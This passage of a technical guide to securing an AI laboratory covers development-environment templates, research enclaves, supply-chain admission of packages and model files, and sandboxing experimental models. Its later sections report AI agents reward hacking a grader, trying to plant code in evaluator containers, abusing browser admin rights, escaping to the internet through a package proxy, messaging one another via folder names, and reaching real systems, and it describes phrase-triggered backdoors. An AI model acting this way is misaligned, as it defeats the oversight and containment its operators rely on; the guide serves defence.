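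The technique also does little about a misbehaving workload, because it keeps outsiders from looking in, but a model inside the protected area already has whatever it needs there. Approving each piece of code doesn't fully solve this. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine several authorised operations to get data out, and that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. Confidential mode also makes such behaviour somewhat harder to notice, because NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling to avoid leaking protected data. Limits on outbound traffic therefore must be enforced outside the VM.

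Access control rules must specify who may query the model and who may change the list of approved measurements. An employee who can add a measurement to that list can approve a program that copies the weights, so each change should require authorisation from two people. Confidential computing helps enforce some of the access rules. The laboratory allows 12 people to read its weights, but if eight others administer its inference servers on ordinary hardware, they can read the weights too, because they can read the servers' memory. Confidential mode prevents this as long as those administrators have no physical access to the servers.

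## Building a pre-configured development environment

Without a standard environment, developers usually install tools on a laptop or shared server until the project works, and their setups end up different. An environment template is a versioned definition from which a site can create identical development or test environments, so each developer starts with one that is already set up.

Suppose 60 of the hypothetical laboratory's 120 staff write code, and a safe setup depends on ten settings. If each person gets each setting right 98 per cent of the time, about 11 of the 60 will have at least one wrong, and the security staff won't know which ones. With a template, somebody chooses the ten settings once, and a developer who changes nothing has a safe environment. The security staff can also compare any copy with the template and investigate the differences.

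Faults are also easier to correct. Agent Sandbox, an open-source tool for creating isolated environments on Kubernetes clusters, used to manage a network policy for each sandbox. According to Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.2.1!*, it now manages one for each template, so an administrator can change a rule for every sandbox made from that template at once.

A wrong setting in the template also reaches all 60 developers, so the laboratory should review template changes as carefully as changes to its production software. Some fixes take effect only in new copies, so a fault in the installed software stays in each running environment until someone replaces that environment.

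### The parts of a template

| Part | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Base image fixed by its hash | The image holds the operating system and tools. A label such as "latest" may point to different files tomorrow, but a hash identifies one exact version. |
| Non-administrator user | Code the developer runs can't easily alter the system's own settings. |
| Short-lived credentials | A credential copied from the environment soon stops working. |
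| No production data or secrets | An intruder finds little worth taking, and a faulty script can't damage live records. |
| Default-deny network | Code can contact only the few services the project needs. |
| Resource limits | A runaway program can't take computing time from everyone else. |
| Logging the user can't switch off | Investigators still have a record if the developer's account is the one that misbehaved. |
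| Automatic deletion | Forgotten copies disappear, along with their old software and anything an intruder installed. |

The sample template in Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* requires a non-administrator user and a memory limit, but it identifies its image by a version label instead of a hash. The accompanying router, which passes traffic to the sandboxes, uses the label "latest-main". A team that copies the sample into production may later run software that nobody on the team has reviewed.

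If somebody puts a secret into the image to save time, all 60 copies will contain it, and deleting it from the next version leaves it in the old ones. The environment should instead get its credentials when a developer opens it. This is especially important if the site starts environments in advance, because a credential issued at startup could sit in an idle copy for hours.

A template also needs something to enforce it, or developers can create an environment without using it. In an example from Kubernetes, the cluster applies a rule called an admission policy before it creates anything. The policy rejects every sandbox that lacks the required isolation software, and the developer gets an error that names the missing setting.

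### Development containers and cloud workstations

Developers build a development container from a definition file that they keep with a project's code, so everyone on the project gets the same tools, often on their own laptops. The container separates one project's software from another's, but it usually shares a folder with the laptop, and the laptop's owner still has to keep the laptop secure.

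Docker's sandboxes for AI coding agents share the current folder by default, and the agent can change any file in it, including Git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically when a developer commits or pushes code. The agent could therefore write a hook that later runs on the developer's laptop, outside the sandbox, with the developer's permissions.

Network defaults vary even within one product. Docker now blocks all destinations until a rule allows them, but accounts created before that change still allow everything, so two colleagues could run the same project under opposite rules unless their organisation sets the policy centrally. Vercel, a cloud-hosting company, gives its sandboxes unrestricted internet access by default and leaves users to list the permitted destinations.

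A cloud workstation runs the whole development environment in a data centre, and the developer connects to it through a browser or code editor. A stolen laptop therefore contains no source code unless someone has downloaded it. The organisation still has to decide whether users can copy text to their own machines and which networks the workstation can reach.

### Agent Sandbox and its pool of ready copies

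Agent Sandbox began as a way to run code written by AI agents, but the project's overview, Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, also lists developer environments and research notebooks among its uses. An administrator owns the template. A developer, or a program acting for one, submits a claim and receives an environment without needing to know the underlying settings. Kubernetes' *What is Agent Sandbox?* adds that the software can delete an environment after a set time, or pause it when idle and resume it when someone connects.

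Agent Sandbox manages environments but relies on other software to isolate the code that runs in them, such as gVisor, which stands between a program and the server's operating-system kernel, or Kata Containers, which gives each environment a small virtual machine. Whoever deploys Agent Sandbox chooses how strong the isolation is.

A "warm pool" reduces waiting by keeping some environments running before anyone requests them. When a request arrives, the software hands over a ready copy and starts a replacement. Starting a basic environment from scratch adds about a second, according to Kubernetes (2026), but heavier ones take much longer. *GKE Agent Sandbox Cuts RL Cold-Starts to Seconds* (Cross, 2026) reports Google's own benchmark on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practises tasks in many sandboxes at once. The time until the first command fell from 45–85 seconds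 to 1–9 seconds, and the worst wait fell from 7.5 minutes to under ten seconds. A pool helps only while it has copies left, so if 300 jobs request environments at the same moment and the pool holds 20, the other 280 have to wait.

Google's managed version blocks incoming traffic except through the router. It also stops sandboxes from contacting private networks but leaves the public internet open. These rules protect the rest of the cluster from sandboxed code, but do little to stop that code from sending out any data it holds. A laboratory with sensitive data has to write its own policy that allows access to an internal package mirror and blocks the internet.

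Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart* includes a stricter template that permits only DNS lookups. As elsewhere on the cluster, the DNS server should answer only for internal names. Kubernetes warns that a cluster without a network-policy engine silently ignores such rules, so the template may have no effect. Because the settings file looks correct even then, somebody has to open a sandbox and try a forbidden connection to check that the rules are enforced.

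Google divides its other safeguards into core rules, which customers can't change, and hardening rules, which they can edit or delete. The core rules include the use of gVisor and a ban on using the server's own network or files. The hardening rules require a non-administrator user and resource limits. The documentation gives a single command for deleting the hardening rules, so few people should have permission to run it.

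### Google's imitation of an air-gapped site

Some organisations run Google's cloud software at air-gapped sites, where the machines have no connection to the internet. Developing there is slow because every tool has to be brought in from outside. GDC Sandbox imitates such a site inside the ordinary Google Cloud. *Emulating the air-gapped experience* (Grover and Banasik, 2025) describes how developers build an application as an image, push it to a repository, run it on a cluster in the sandbox, and then move it to the real site.

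A Gartner analyst warns that without such a rehearsal, teams build on commercial cloud services, then discover that the secure environment doesn't offer some of them and have to rewrite the application.

The imitation has limits. According to Google Cloud's *About GDC Sandbox*, each sandbox is refreshed monthly, which deletes all its data, so developers have a fairly strong reason to keep their work in a repository. The sandbox also uses a fake identity provider with a default user account. An application that works there may still have the wrong permissions at the real site, so the team has to test access again after the move. Because the sandbox runs in a connected cloud, developers must also keep secret data out of it.

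### Trusted research environments

A trusted research environment lets researchers analyse sensitive data, such as health records, without taking the data out of it. Many operators organise their rules under the "Five Safes", which cover people, projects, data, settings and outputs. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, built the Data Safe Haven, software that creates a separate environment for each project and grades projects by sensitivity.

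The Alan Turing Institute's *Sensitivity tiers* describes five tiers, from 0 to 4. The lowest two require a multifactor login and a remote desktop in the browser. Tier 2 blocks outbound internet connections and copy-and-paste to the user's device, and it accepts connections only from agreed network addresses. Users can still install anything from PyPI and CRAN, two large public package collections, through a proxy. At Tier 3, they can install only an agreed subset. The institute itself also requires managed computers at Tier 3, in rooms that unknown people can't enter. The software doesn't support Tier 4, and the institute has never had a Tier 4 project.

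The Alan Turing Institute's *Determine security tier* requires approval to move data in or out at Tier 2 and above. With tiers, a project using public data avoids the restrictions placed on one using medical data, but this depends on someone choosing the right tier. According to the institute's *Built-in technical controls*, a system manager can also relax most of the controls for a particular project.

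*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes pre-configured environments for training AI on hazardous biological data, with isolated machines, controlled package installation and secure access to GPUs. The computing part seems practical, but checking what leaves the environment is harder. Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 operators for *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* and found mature processes for studies that use classical statistics. A reviewer can't check several billion model weights for patient information the way they can check a table of averages for a row that describes a single patient.

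Much of this checking is still manual. *FAIR by design (TRACE)* describes another research environment, where the data owner reviews outputs by hand and the operators have not yet built a monitored export system.

| Environment | What it separates | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Development container on a laptop | One project's tools from another's | The laptop's security and the shared folder |
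| Cloud workstation | Code and data from the laptop | Network rules, downloads and the choice of data |
| Agent Sandbox in Google's cloud | Untrusted code from the servers and private networks | Blocking the internet and fixing the image by its hash |
| GDC Sandbox | Development from the real air-gapped site | Saving work, testing real permissions, keeping secrets out |
| Data Safe Haven at Tier 3 | Sensitive data from the internet and users' devices | Choosing the tier and judging what may leave |

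### What NIST asks of development environments

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is a general list of practices for software producers. Its draft revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), recommends that organisations separate and protect each environment they use for development, building, testing and distribution, and harden the machines developers work on.

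The framework sets outcomes and gives examples of how to reach them. An organisation might allow only the internet access an environment needs, minimise human access to build servers, and give developers one machine for development and another for everything else. Booth and colleagues also suggest a zero-trust architecture for both the machines and the infrastructure behind them. Under a new practice in the draft, organisations would update their environments as threats and tools change. A template makes this easier because staff have only one definition to update.

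NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) supplements the framework for AI. It recommends keeping sensitive data only in approved environments, continuously searching every environment for unencrypted secrets, storing model weights apart from training data, and allowing only indirect access to the weights. It asks organisations to consider denying people any access to the weights. It also suggests doing all model development in approved environments, which would rule out a researcher's own laptop.

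The supplement rates separating environments as high priority and hardening developers' machines as medium, and it adds no AI-specific guidance on hardening. The medium rating looks outdated now that AI agents run on many of those machines with the developer's permissions.

NIST's web page for the *Secure Software Development Framework* lists version 1.1 as final. NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by 31 March 2026. SecureWorld describes a companion guide, drafted with 14 industry partners, that gives more practical detail on building pre-configured development environments.

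Williams and Migues (2025), in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, interviewed 61 practitioners at nine companies that had made a particular effort on supply-chain security. The companies' protections against newer attacks through software components and build infrastructure were still in the early stages, and their most widely adopted measures predated that effort. Companies that haven't made such an effort are probably further behind.

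### A template for fine-tuning on medical letters

Suppose a hospital hires the hypothetical laboratory to fine-tune a published model with eight billion weights, so that it can summarise medical letters. The hospital supplies 40,000 letters that identify patients. Six researchers will do the work, and the laboratory writes this template for them:

```
template:  letter-summaries
version:   14
owner:     platform team; two people approve each change

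image:     python-gpu, sha256:4e91...c07a   # full hash in the real file
isolation: required; refuse to start without it
user:      researcher, no administrator rights

credentials:
  issue:     when a researcher opens the environment
  lifetime:  1 hour, renewed during an active session

data:
  include:   2,000 invented letters
  forbid:    real letters, customer data, stored passwords

network:
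  default:   deny, in both directions
  accept:    the researcher's session, through the login gateway
  allow:
    - package mirror: download only
    - code repository: this project only
    - job queue: submit a job, read its filtered status

limits:    8 processor cores, 64 GB memory, 1 GPU, 200 GB disk
logging:   commands and connections, collected from outside
clipboard: into the environment only

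delete:
  after:     7 days, with a warning on day 6
  keep:      code already in the repository
```

The environment contains no real letters because researchers spend most of their time on mistakes that show up just as well with invented ones. When the code works, a researcher submits a training job, which reads the real letters under its own workload identity. An intruder who takes over a researcher's environment gets 2,000 letters about fictional people but can still try to submit a job, so each job needs a second person's approval.

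Testing with invented data doesn't reveal every fault. Real letters may contain scanned tables or misspelt headings, so a job that worked in development may fail after an hour. The error message might quote a patient's letter, so the job queue returns only an error code and a line number. Two of the six researchers are allowed to view the letter that caused the failure, in a separate environment with controls like those of the Data Safe Haven's Tier 3.

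The seven-day deletion will annoy people at first because the researchers lose any settings they changed by hand. Useful changes have to go into version 15 of the template, where everyone gets them.

### From development to production

The team's work passes through six stages:

1. **Development.** A researcher finishes a change using the invented letters. A colleague reviews the code, and a scanner searches it for passwords and patient details.
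2. **Build.** A build server that no researcher can log in to turns the reviewed code into an image and signs the image's hash.
3. **Testing.** The image runs in a fresh environment with invented letters it hasn't processed before. The tests check the summaries and also try to open a web page, which must fail.
4. **Training.** Two people approve the job. It reads the real letters and writes the finished model to a folder that the researchers can't open.
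5. **Output check.** Someone outside the team tests whether the model repeats patients' letters.
6. **Production.** The model registry accepts the file only if signed records link it to the reviewed code, the tested image and the output check. The inference server uses its own credentials and at first handles only 5 per cent of the hospital's requests.

The registry should enforce these checks automatically, because people under pressure skip them. In *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI*, 75 per cent of respondents admitted that they often or sometimes knowingly deploy vulnerable code. A common reason was the belief that existing controls would reduce the risk. The laboratory also needs a way to return to the previous model if the new one fails, and it should keep that model's records.

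The output check deserves the most caution. Suppose the tester picks 1,000 of the real letters at random, gives the model the opening of each, and finds that it never continues with the patient's actual text. By a standard rule of thumb, zero cases in *n* trials means the true rate is below 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Here that limit is 0.3 per cent, or 120 of the 40,000 letters. A different kind of prompt might extract more.

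A clean test therefore doesn't make the model safe to publish. NIST's supplement recommends tracking models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict them to people already authorised to see that data. The laboratory can follow this recommendation by offering the model only to the hospital's authorised staff and deleting its own copy when the contract ends.

### When developers work around the environment

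These controls fail if researchers work outside the environment. A researcher who needs a package missing from the mirror and expects to wait two days for it may copy the code to a personal laptop and install the package there. The laboratory's logs will show nothing unusual because they don't cover the laptop.

Surveys suggest that such behaviour is common. ITPro's *Majority of engineers bypass security controls to do their job* reports that 83 per cent of 1,000 IT, security and engineering professionals surveyed in North America admitted to bypassing security controls to get work done. Two-thirds said their organisation's policies blocked the way they worked or were based on a misunderstanding of it. Tailscale commissioned the survey and sells an alternative to the older access tools it criticises, so the exact figure deserves some scepticism. The survey also covers security controls in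 general, and people may bypass a ready-made environment more or less often.

False alarms have a similar effect. In Aikido's *State of AI Security Development 2026*, two-thirds of respondents said false alarms lead them to bypass security, dismiss findings or delay fixes. Aikido sells security tools too, but both results fit the Alan Turing Institute's view that more security "inevitably decreases usability", which is its reason for having tiers.

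When people can't work around the controls, their work takes longer. *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* describes researchers who could view their data only in one monitored building in Edinburgh, where staff checked the results before release. They used the building over 442 days in 2017 and 2018, and several problems made their projects longer than planned. This is one team's experience, but the researchers had chosen this data because they expected it to be quicker to get.

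Slow startup is the easiest complaint to fix. If 30 developers each open ten environments a day and wait 85 seconds for each, together they lose about seven hours a day. At nine seconds, they lose 45 minutes. Keeping a few idle copies ready probably costs less than the developer time it saves, and it gives developers one less reason to leave old environments running for weeks.

Developers working under strict rules need a quick way to request exceptions. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes sandbox software for AI agents that blocks connections to unlisted addresses, logs each attempt and shows it to an operator, who can approve it. The laboratory could promise an answer within 20 minutes during working hours and give each exception an expiry date. If five people request the same exception in a month, it should be added to the template. Developers shouldn't approve their own requests, particularly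 when an agent is working in the same environment, because an exception made for the developer also opens the connection to the agent.

Staff can look for workarounds by comparing the repository log with the log of environment sessions. If a researcher keeps pushing new code but hasn't opened an environment for two weeks, the work is happening on another machine. Staff should first ask the researcher what the environment lacks. A researcher who expects punishment will hide the next workaround better, perhaps by opening the environment every morning and leaving it idle.

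## Admitting packages, datasets and model files

A developer in a correctly configured environment can still install a malicious package from the site's own mirror. Installing a package, opening a dataset or loading a model file from outside often runs code that a stranger wrote, so a site has to treat everything it brings in as a possible attack.

Many software packages run scripts during installation, before anyone has used them. A container image bundles a program with much of an operating system, and may include hundreds of packages that nobody chose individually. Datasets can also do harm, because a program has to parse them. In HDF5, a common format for scientific data, a file can point to another file that holds its data. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its models published a dataset in July 2026 that used this feature to make a server at Hugging Face, the largest public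 host of AI models, return the server's own files, including credentials. It is therefore safest to parse a new dataset in a disposable virtual machine with no secrets or network access, and to convert the data to a plain format there.

### Model files that run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in method of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple attack in which one instruction imports a function that runs operating-system commands, and a later one calls it with the attacker's command. The command runs while the model is loading, before anyone uses the model.

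*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 per cent of popular Hugging Face repositories contained pickle files in March 2025. Qin and colleagues looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3 per cent of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The second sample leaves out older models that people still download, so the two figures don't measure how far pickle use has fallen.

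Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compare most of the alternatives:

| Format | What the file contains | Risk when a program loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Runs whatever code the file's author chose |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of calculations, and the weights | Can also run code by design |
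| Keras archive | A description of the model, and the weights | "Safe mode" blocks some code, but researchers have bypassed it |
| ONNX | A graph limited to set operations, and the weights | Unlikely to run code |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and often a template for prompts | No code by design, but the loader has to interpret the template |
| Safetensors | Weights and a short description of their layout | No code by design |

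Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools whose developers presented them as safer than pickle. In one attack, a plain settings file listed Python's command-running function as a layer of the model, and Keras ran it. The developers have fixed these flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on Keras's safe mode for that level of protection.

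PyTorch, the most widely used AI library, now loads pickle files in a restricted mode that permits only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the pickle-only repositories they sampled contained a model that cannot be loaded in this mode. Some libraries turn off the restriction so that their models keep working.

Safetensors removes the most direct attack, but a model still needs code that defines its layers. Libraries include this code for standard designs, but unusual designs often need Python files from the model's publisher, which can contain any code. Publishers also tend to leave the old pickle copy beside the new file, where a program may load it by mistake. The loader may also have bugs.

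Scanners are of limited help in checking model files. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Hugging Face's pickle scanner wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. At that rate, a laboratory that checks 40 harmless pickle files a month would have to investigate about ten of them. None of the three existing scanners they tested could read malicious pickle data packed in certain unusual ways. Their own scanner detected all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of harmless ones, but they also built the test set, and an attacker can study a published scanner.

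The hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 GPUs would do better to admit model files only in safetensors format. If a model is available only as a pickle file, staff can convert it in a disposable virtual machine and keep only the weights.

### The admission procedure

The laboratory's procedure has seven steps:

1. Someone requests an exact version and names its source. For a package the site has never used, a member of staff checks that the name isn't a lookalike of a popular one.
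2. A quarantine server downloads the file and everything it depends on, and records each file's hash. This server can reach the internet but holds no valuable credentials and has no route to the cluster.
3. Scanners search for malware, known flaws, installation scripts and unsafe model formats. Anything that has to run does so in a disposable virtual machine without network access.
4. The server compares the signature and build record with the publisher and source repository it expects.
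5. The file waits until seven days after its upload. The server then repeats the scans and checks whether anyone has reported or withdrawn the file.
6. The server copies the approved file to the mirror's storage.
7. Jobs and developers can read the file but not change it. Each project keeps a lock file, which lists the hash of every package it uses, and the installer refuses anything that doesn't match.

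The wait achieves little without the second check in step 5, which is easy to leave out. The wait should also be counted from the upload of each file, not from the release of the version, because some package collections let a publisher add files to an old release. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, now prevents this by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in July.

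Rules like a seven-day wait drive developers to their own laptops. The quarantine server can avoid most of the annoyance by fetching new versions of packages the site already uses as soon as they appear, so the week has usually passed before anyone asks for them. Security fixes need a faster route because attackers may exploit the old version in the meantime. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular update tools, skip the delay for security updates by default. The laboratory could do the same after a staff member has read the changes.

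### What signatures and build records prove

A digital signature shows that a file hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. Build provenance is a record of which system built a file and from which source code. The usual scale for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which has three build levels above zero.

| Evidence | What it proves | How it can still mislead |
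|---|---|---|
| Hash in a lock file | The file is the one somebody chose earlier | The earlier choice may have been malicious |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed the file | A thief may hold the key |
| SLSA Level 1 | A build record exists | The publisher can write anything in it |
| SLSA Level 2 | A hosted build service made and signed the record | A malicious build step may be able to tamper with it |
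| SLSA Level 3 | The service also isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from them | The source or build instructions may themselves be malicious |
| Model signature | No file in the model has changed since the signer approved it | The signer may not know what the model learned |

A model's signature has to cover all of its files, not just the weights. A large model comes as dozens of files, including settings and the table that turns text into tokens, and changing that table can alter the model's behaviour too. The signer therefore lists the hash of every file and signs the list. The publisher can add a record of the training data and code, but an outsider can hardly check it, because repeating the training would be very expensive and would probably produce slightly different weights.

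These checks also depend on the package collection that accepts the upload. Under the Trusted Publishing method, a project names a build workflow that may release its packages, and the workflow uses a short-lived token instead of a stored password. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported that a flaw in the version used by npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, had exposed over 1,500 packages to attackers.

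### Three compromises in 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that passes requests to many companies' AI models, so a machine that runs it often holds the keys to accounts with all those companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions that stole credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads. The first report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the versions after 2 hours 32 minutes. Trend Micro attributes the discovery to a bug in the malware that crashed people's machines, so a more careful attacker might have had much longer.

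LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean throughout the attack, according to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, so reviewing it would not have revealed the compromise. Step 5 would have stopped the attack. Lock files would have protected existing projects too, but PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. The upload token the attackers used had leaked through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner, so a site's scanners also need to go through the admission procedure.

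On 11 May, an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Researchers noticed within about 20 minutes (InfoQ, 2026). The attacker abused the permissions of TanStack's own build workflow and didn't need to steal an npm token. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, calls the wider outbreak the first documented npm malware with valid SLSA Level 3 provenance. The provenance correctly recorded that TanStack's workflow had built the packages, so Step 4 would have passed all of them.

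The TanStack attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and the malware took some credentials from code repositories those employees could open. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company was already introducing a minimum age for packages. It had sped up this work after 31 March, when the workflow that signs its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, another JavaScript library (The Hacker News, 2026). The two devices didn't have the new settings yet, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

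LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after the March attack, but on 21 October its official pipeline published another version that stole credentials. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone had put in a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the release and to approve it. An approval step adds little protection if a stored token is enough to pass it. Requiring the approver to touch a hardware key would have made the attack harder.

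The October version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) adds that the pipeline had signed it and that container tags such as "latest" pointed to infected images for about another hour. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. A site that pinned its images by hash would have kept the old image, and step 5 would have stopped both the package and the infected images.

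A delay would therefore have worked in all three cases, including the two in which the release came from the project's genuine pipeline. It takes little effort, but it works only if somebody else finds the attack before the delay ends. Each of these attacks was found in less than two hours, but in 2024 a backdoor in the compression tool xz-utils remained undetected in published versions for about five weeks.

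### A package mirror that is no way out

Nearly every job needs access to the mirror, which makes it an obvious target for a job trying to escape its isolation. The laboratory therefore uses two machines. The quarantine server can reach the internet but does not communicate with jobs. It writes approved files to storage that the mirror can only read. The mirror serves these files to jobs and has no route to the internet or to the quarantine server.

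Many sites use a single proxy that fetches packages when a job requests them. Willison (2026) found in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* that ChatGPT's sandbox blocks general outbound traffic but lets package installers connect through curated internal proxies. If such a proxy has a live connection upstream, a single flaw in it can give jobs a path through it to the internet. OpenAI's models reached the internet this way in July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had removed a credential shared by many jobs and blocked the vulnerable functions it knew of, but the models found others.

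A site with only one server can disconnect all jobs while the mirror downloads, then disconnect the internet before reconnecting them. It must also rebuild the server from a clean image before each download. Otherwise, a job that has compromised the mirror can leave a program there that waits for the internet connection.

Jobs should not have permission to write to the mirror, and any packages they build should go in a separate store. Blocking uploads is not enough, because OpenAI's agents also left one another messages in folder names. A request should leave nothing that another job can read, so the mirror shouldn't create folders on request or display search histories.

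Each run should contact the mirror under its own workload identity. If a run starts probing the mirror, staff can then cut it off without stopping the others.

The mirror's software should be as simple as possible. A plain web server is enough to send files to jobs. A full repository manager also handles accounts, plugins and token renewal, any of which may have flaws. According to Willison, the notes for a July release of JFrog's Artifactory, the product involved at OpenAI, list eight vulnerabilities reported by OpenAI staff.

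### Learned behaviour

Suppose a publisher trains a model to write good code but add a hidden vulnerability when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The publisher saves the weights as safetensors and signs them. The file contains no code for a scanner to find, the signature is genuine, and a seven-day wait doesn't expose the vulnerability because nobody else has used the phrase.

Testing a model's behaviour before admission can catch some hidden weaknesses. But if one phrase in 100,000 triggers the weakness and a tester tries 1,000 different phrases at random, the chance of finding it is 1 per cent. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* lists "static model signing without continuous validation" among the ways older security designs fail. Rechecking the hash each time a server loads the model catches later tampering, but it can't catch behaviour that was already there when the publisher signed the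 model.

The publisher may not know about the behaviour either, for example if someone else poisoned the training data. A signature helps a site decide whose models to try and whom to contact about a problem, but it doesn't justify giving a model more access than unreviewed code from the same publisher would get.

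## Isolating experimental models

A model still in training has no record of behaviour to judge it by, and even a signed model from a reputable publisher may misbehave. Sites therefore run such models in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. Engineers designed most sandboxes to contain software written by people, but an experimental model can keep writing new code while it runs and try a different way to escape each time.

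### What has to be isolated

A model's process reads text and produces tokens. It holds the weights and needs GPUs, but it can't open a file or a network connection by itself. Another program, called the harness, reads the tokens and runs any commands they contain. The results then go to other software, such as a grader that scores them or a viewer that staff use to inspect them.

The code and the model's process should run on different machines, because code that breaks out of its sandbox could otherwise copy the weights. Anthropic's August 2026 rules for outside testers allow the sandbox to connect only to the model's interface and require the keys to that interface to stay outside the sandbox. A proxy can add the key to each request. Code that takes over the sandbox then finds neither the weights nor a credential it could use elsewhere.

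In August, OpenAI extended its isolation rules to an easily overlooked target, the programs that read a model's output and might be compromised by it. Its technical report gives good reasons for doing so. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library and could send test inputs to a hidden copy to see the results. The agent exploited a flaw in this setup to write files into the hidden copy's environment, read the program and submitted an exact copy. It earned a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. Other models tried to put malicious code into the container of the program evaluating them, although OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors read.

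A grader should run in its own sandbox, start fresh for each answer, and return only a score. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, which leaves little room for an attack on the program that reads it.

Tools inside the sandbox also need least privilege. OpenAI describes an agent that had to make a social media post show a particular time, on a site with no setting for it. The agent found that its browser ran with administrator rights and used them to change the time. Running the browser as an ordinary user might have prevented this, but stronger isolation around the sandbox would not have.

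### Five boundaries in order of strength

Programs get files, memory and network connections from the operating-system kernel through system calls. An ordinary container relies on the server's kernel to keep jobs apart. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Linux namespaces hide other processes, files and networks; control groups limit processor time and memory; and a filter called seccomp can block selected system calls. All the containers on a server still share one kernel.

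gVisor intercepts many system calls before they reach that kernel. An attacker may then need one flaw to take over gVisor and another to get from there into the server. A microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, relies on features of the processor to separate it from the server. Firecracker, which Amazon developed, runs microVMs, and Kata Containers lets ordinary cluster tools start them as if they were containers.

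| Boundary | What the job shares | What one flaw exposes | Start-up and overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The server's kernel | A kernel flaw exposes every job on the server | Usually under a second, with little slowdown |
| Container with gVisor | The server's kernel, with gVisor in between | A gVisor flaw exposes the sandbox and opens an attack on the server | Usually under a second, but file-heavy programs can slow down a lot |
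| MicroVM | The hypervisor, the processor and its caches | A flaw in the microVM's kernel exposes that microVM, and a hypervisor flaw exposes the server | About 0.125 seconds and under 5 MB of memory for Firecracker |
| Dedicated machine | The network and the remote power controls | The whole machine, and later jobs if the attacker alters its firmware | Minutes to restart, and idle capacity between jobs |
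| Air-gapped site | People and disks that go in and out | Potentially everything at the site | Hours or days to bring in a new tool |

The Firecracker figures are Amazon's own and are for a minimal virtual machine. How much gVisor slows a program depends on the program's use of system calls. Arithmetic needs few of them and hardly slows down. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu et al., 2019) found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long under gVisor and that opening a file could take 216 times as long. gVisor has changed since then, so a site should measure the slowdown on its own jobs.

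Start-up time is rarely a good reason to choose a weaker isolation boundary, because a delay of an eighth of a second is negligible in a task that runs for several minutes.

A stronger boundary mostly increases the number of flaws an attacker has to combine, but an attacker could still find them all. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent fixes to gVisor, Kata Containers, Docker's Moby and the Linux kernel after its models attacked its new sandboxes.

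Even a strong boundary won't contain a model if the network is left open. Anthropic runs its cyber evaluations on dedicated infrastructure without access to its sensitive internal systems. But in three incidents it disclosed in July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems without having to break out of a test environment, because a third party's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

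The instructions had also said there was no internet access, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to forbid internet access rather than state that there is none.

### Why GPUs weaken isolation

Code in a sandbox can usually run with a simplified, simulated disk or network card, but a GPU is useful only if the code can command it almost directly. In an ordinary container, those commands go to the GPU maker's driver, a large program that runs inside the server's kernel. A flaw in the driver may give the code control of the server. gVisor reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because it still passes an approved subset of the commands to the same driver.

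The tools that connect containers to GPUs can have flaws too. In July 2025, the security company Wiz showed that an attacker could use a three-line container definition to take over a server through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit.

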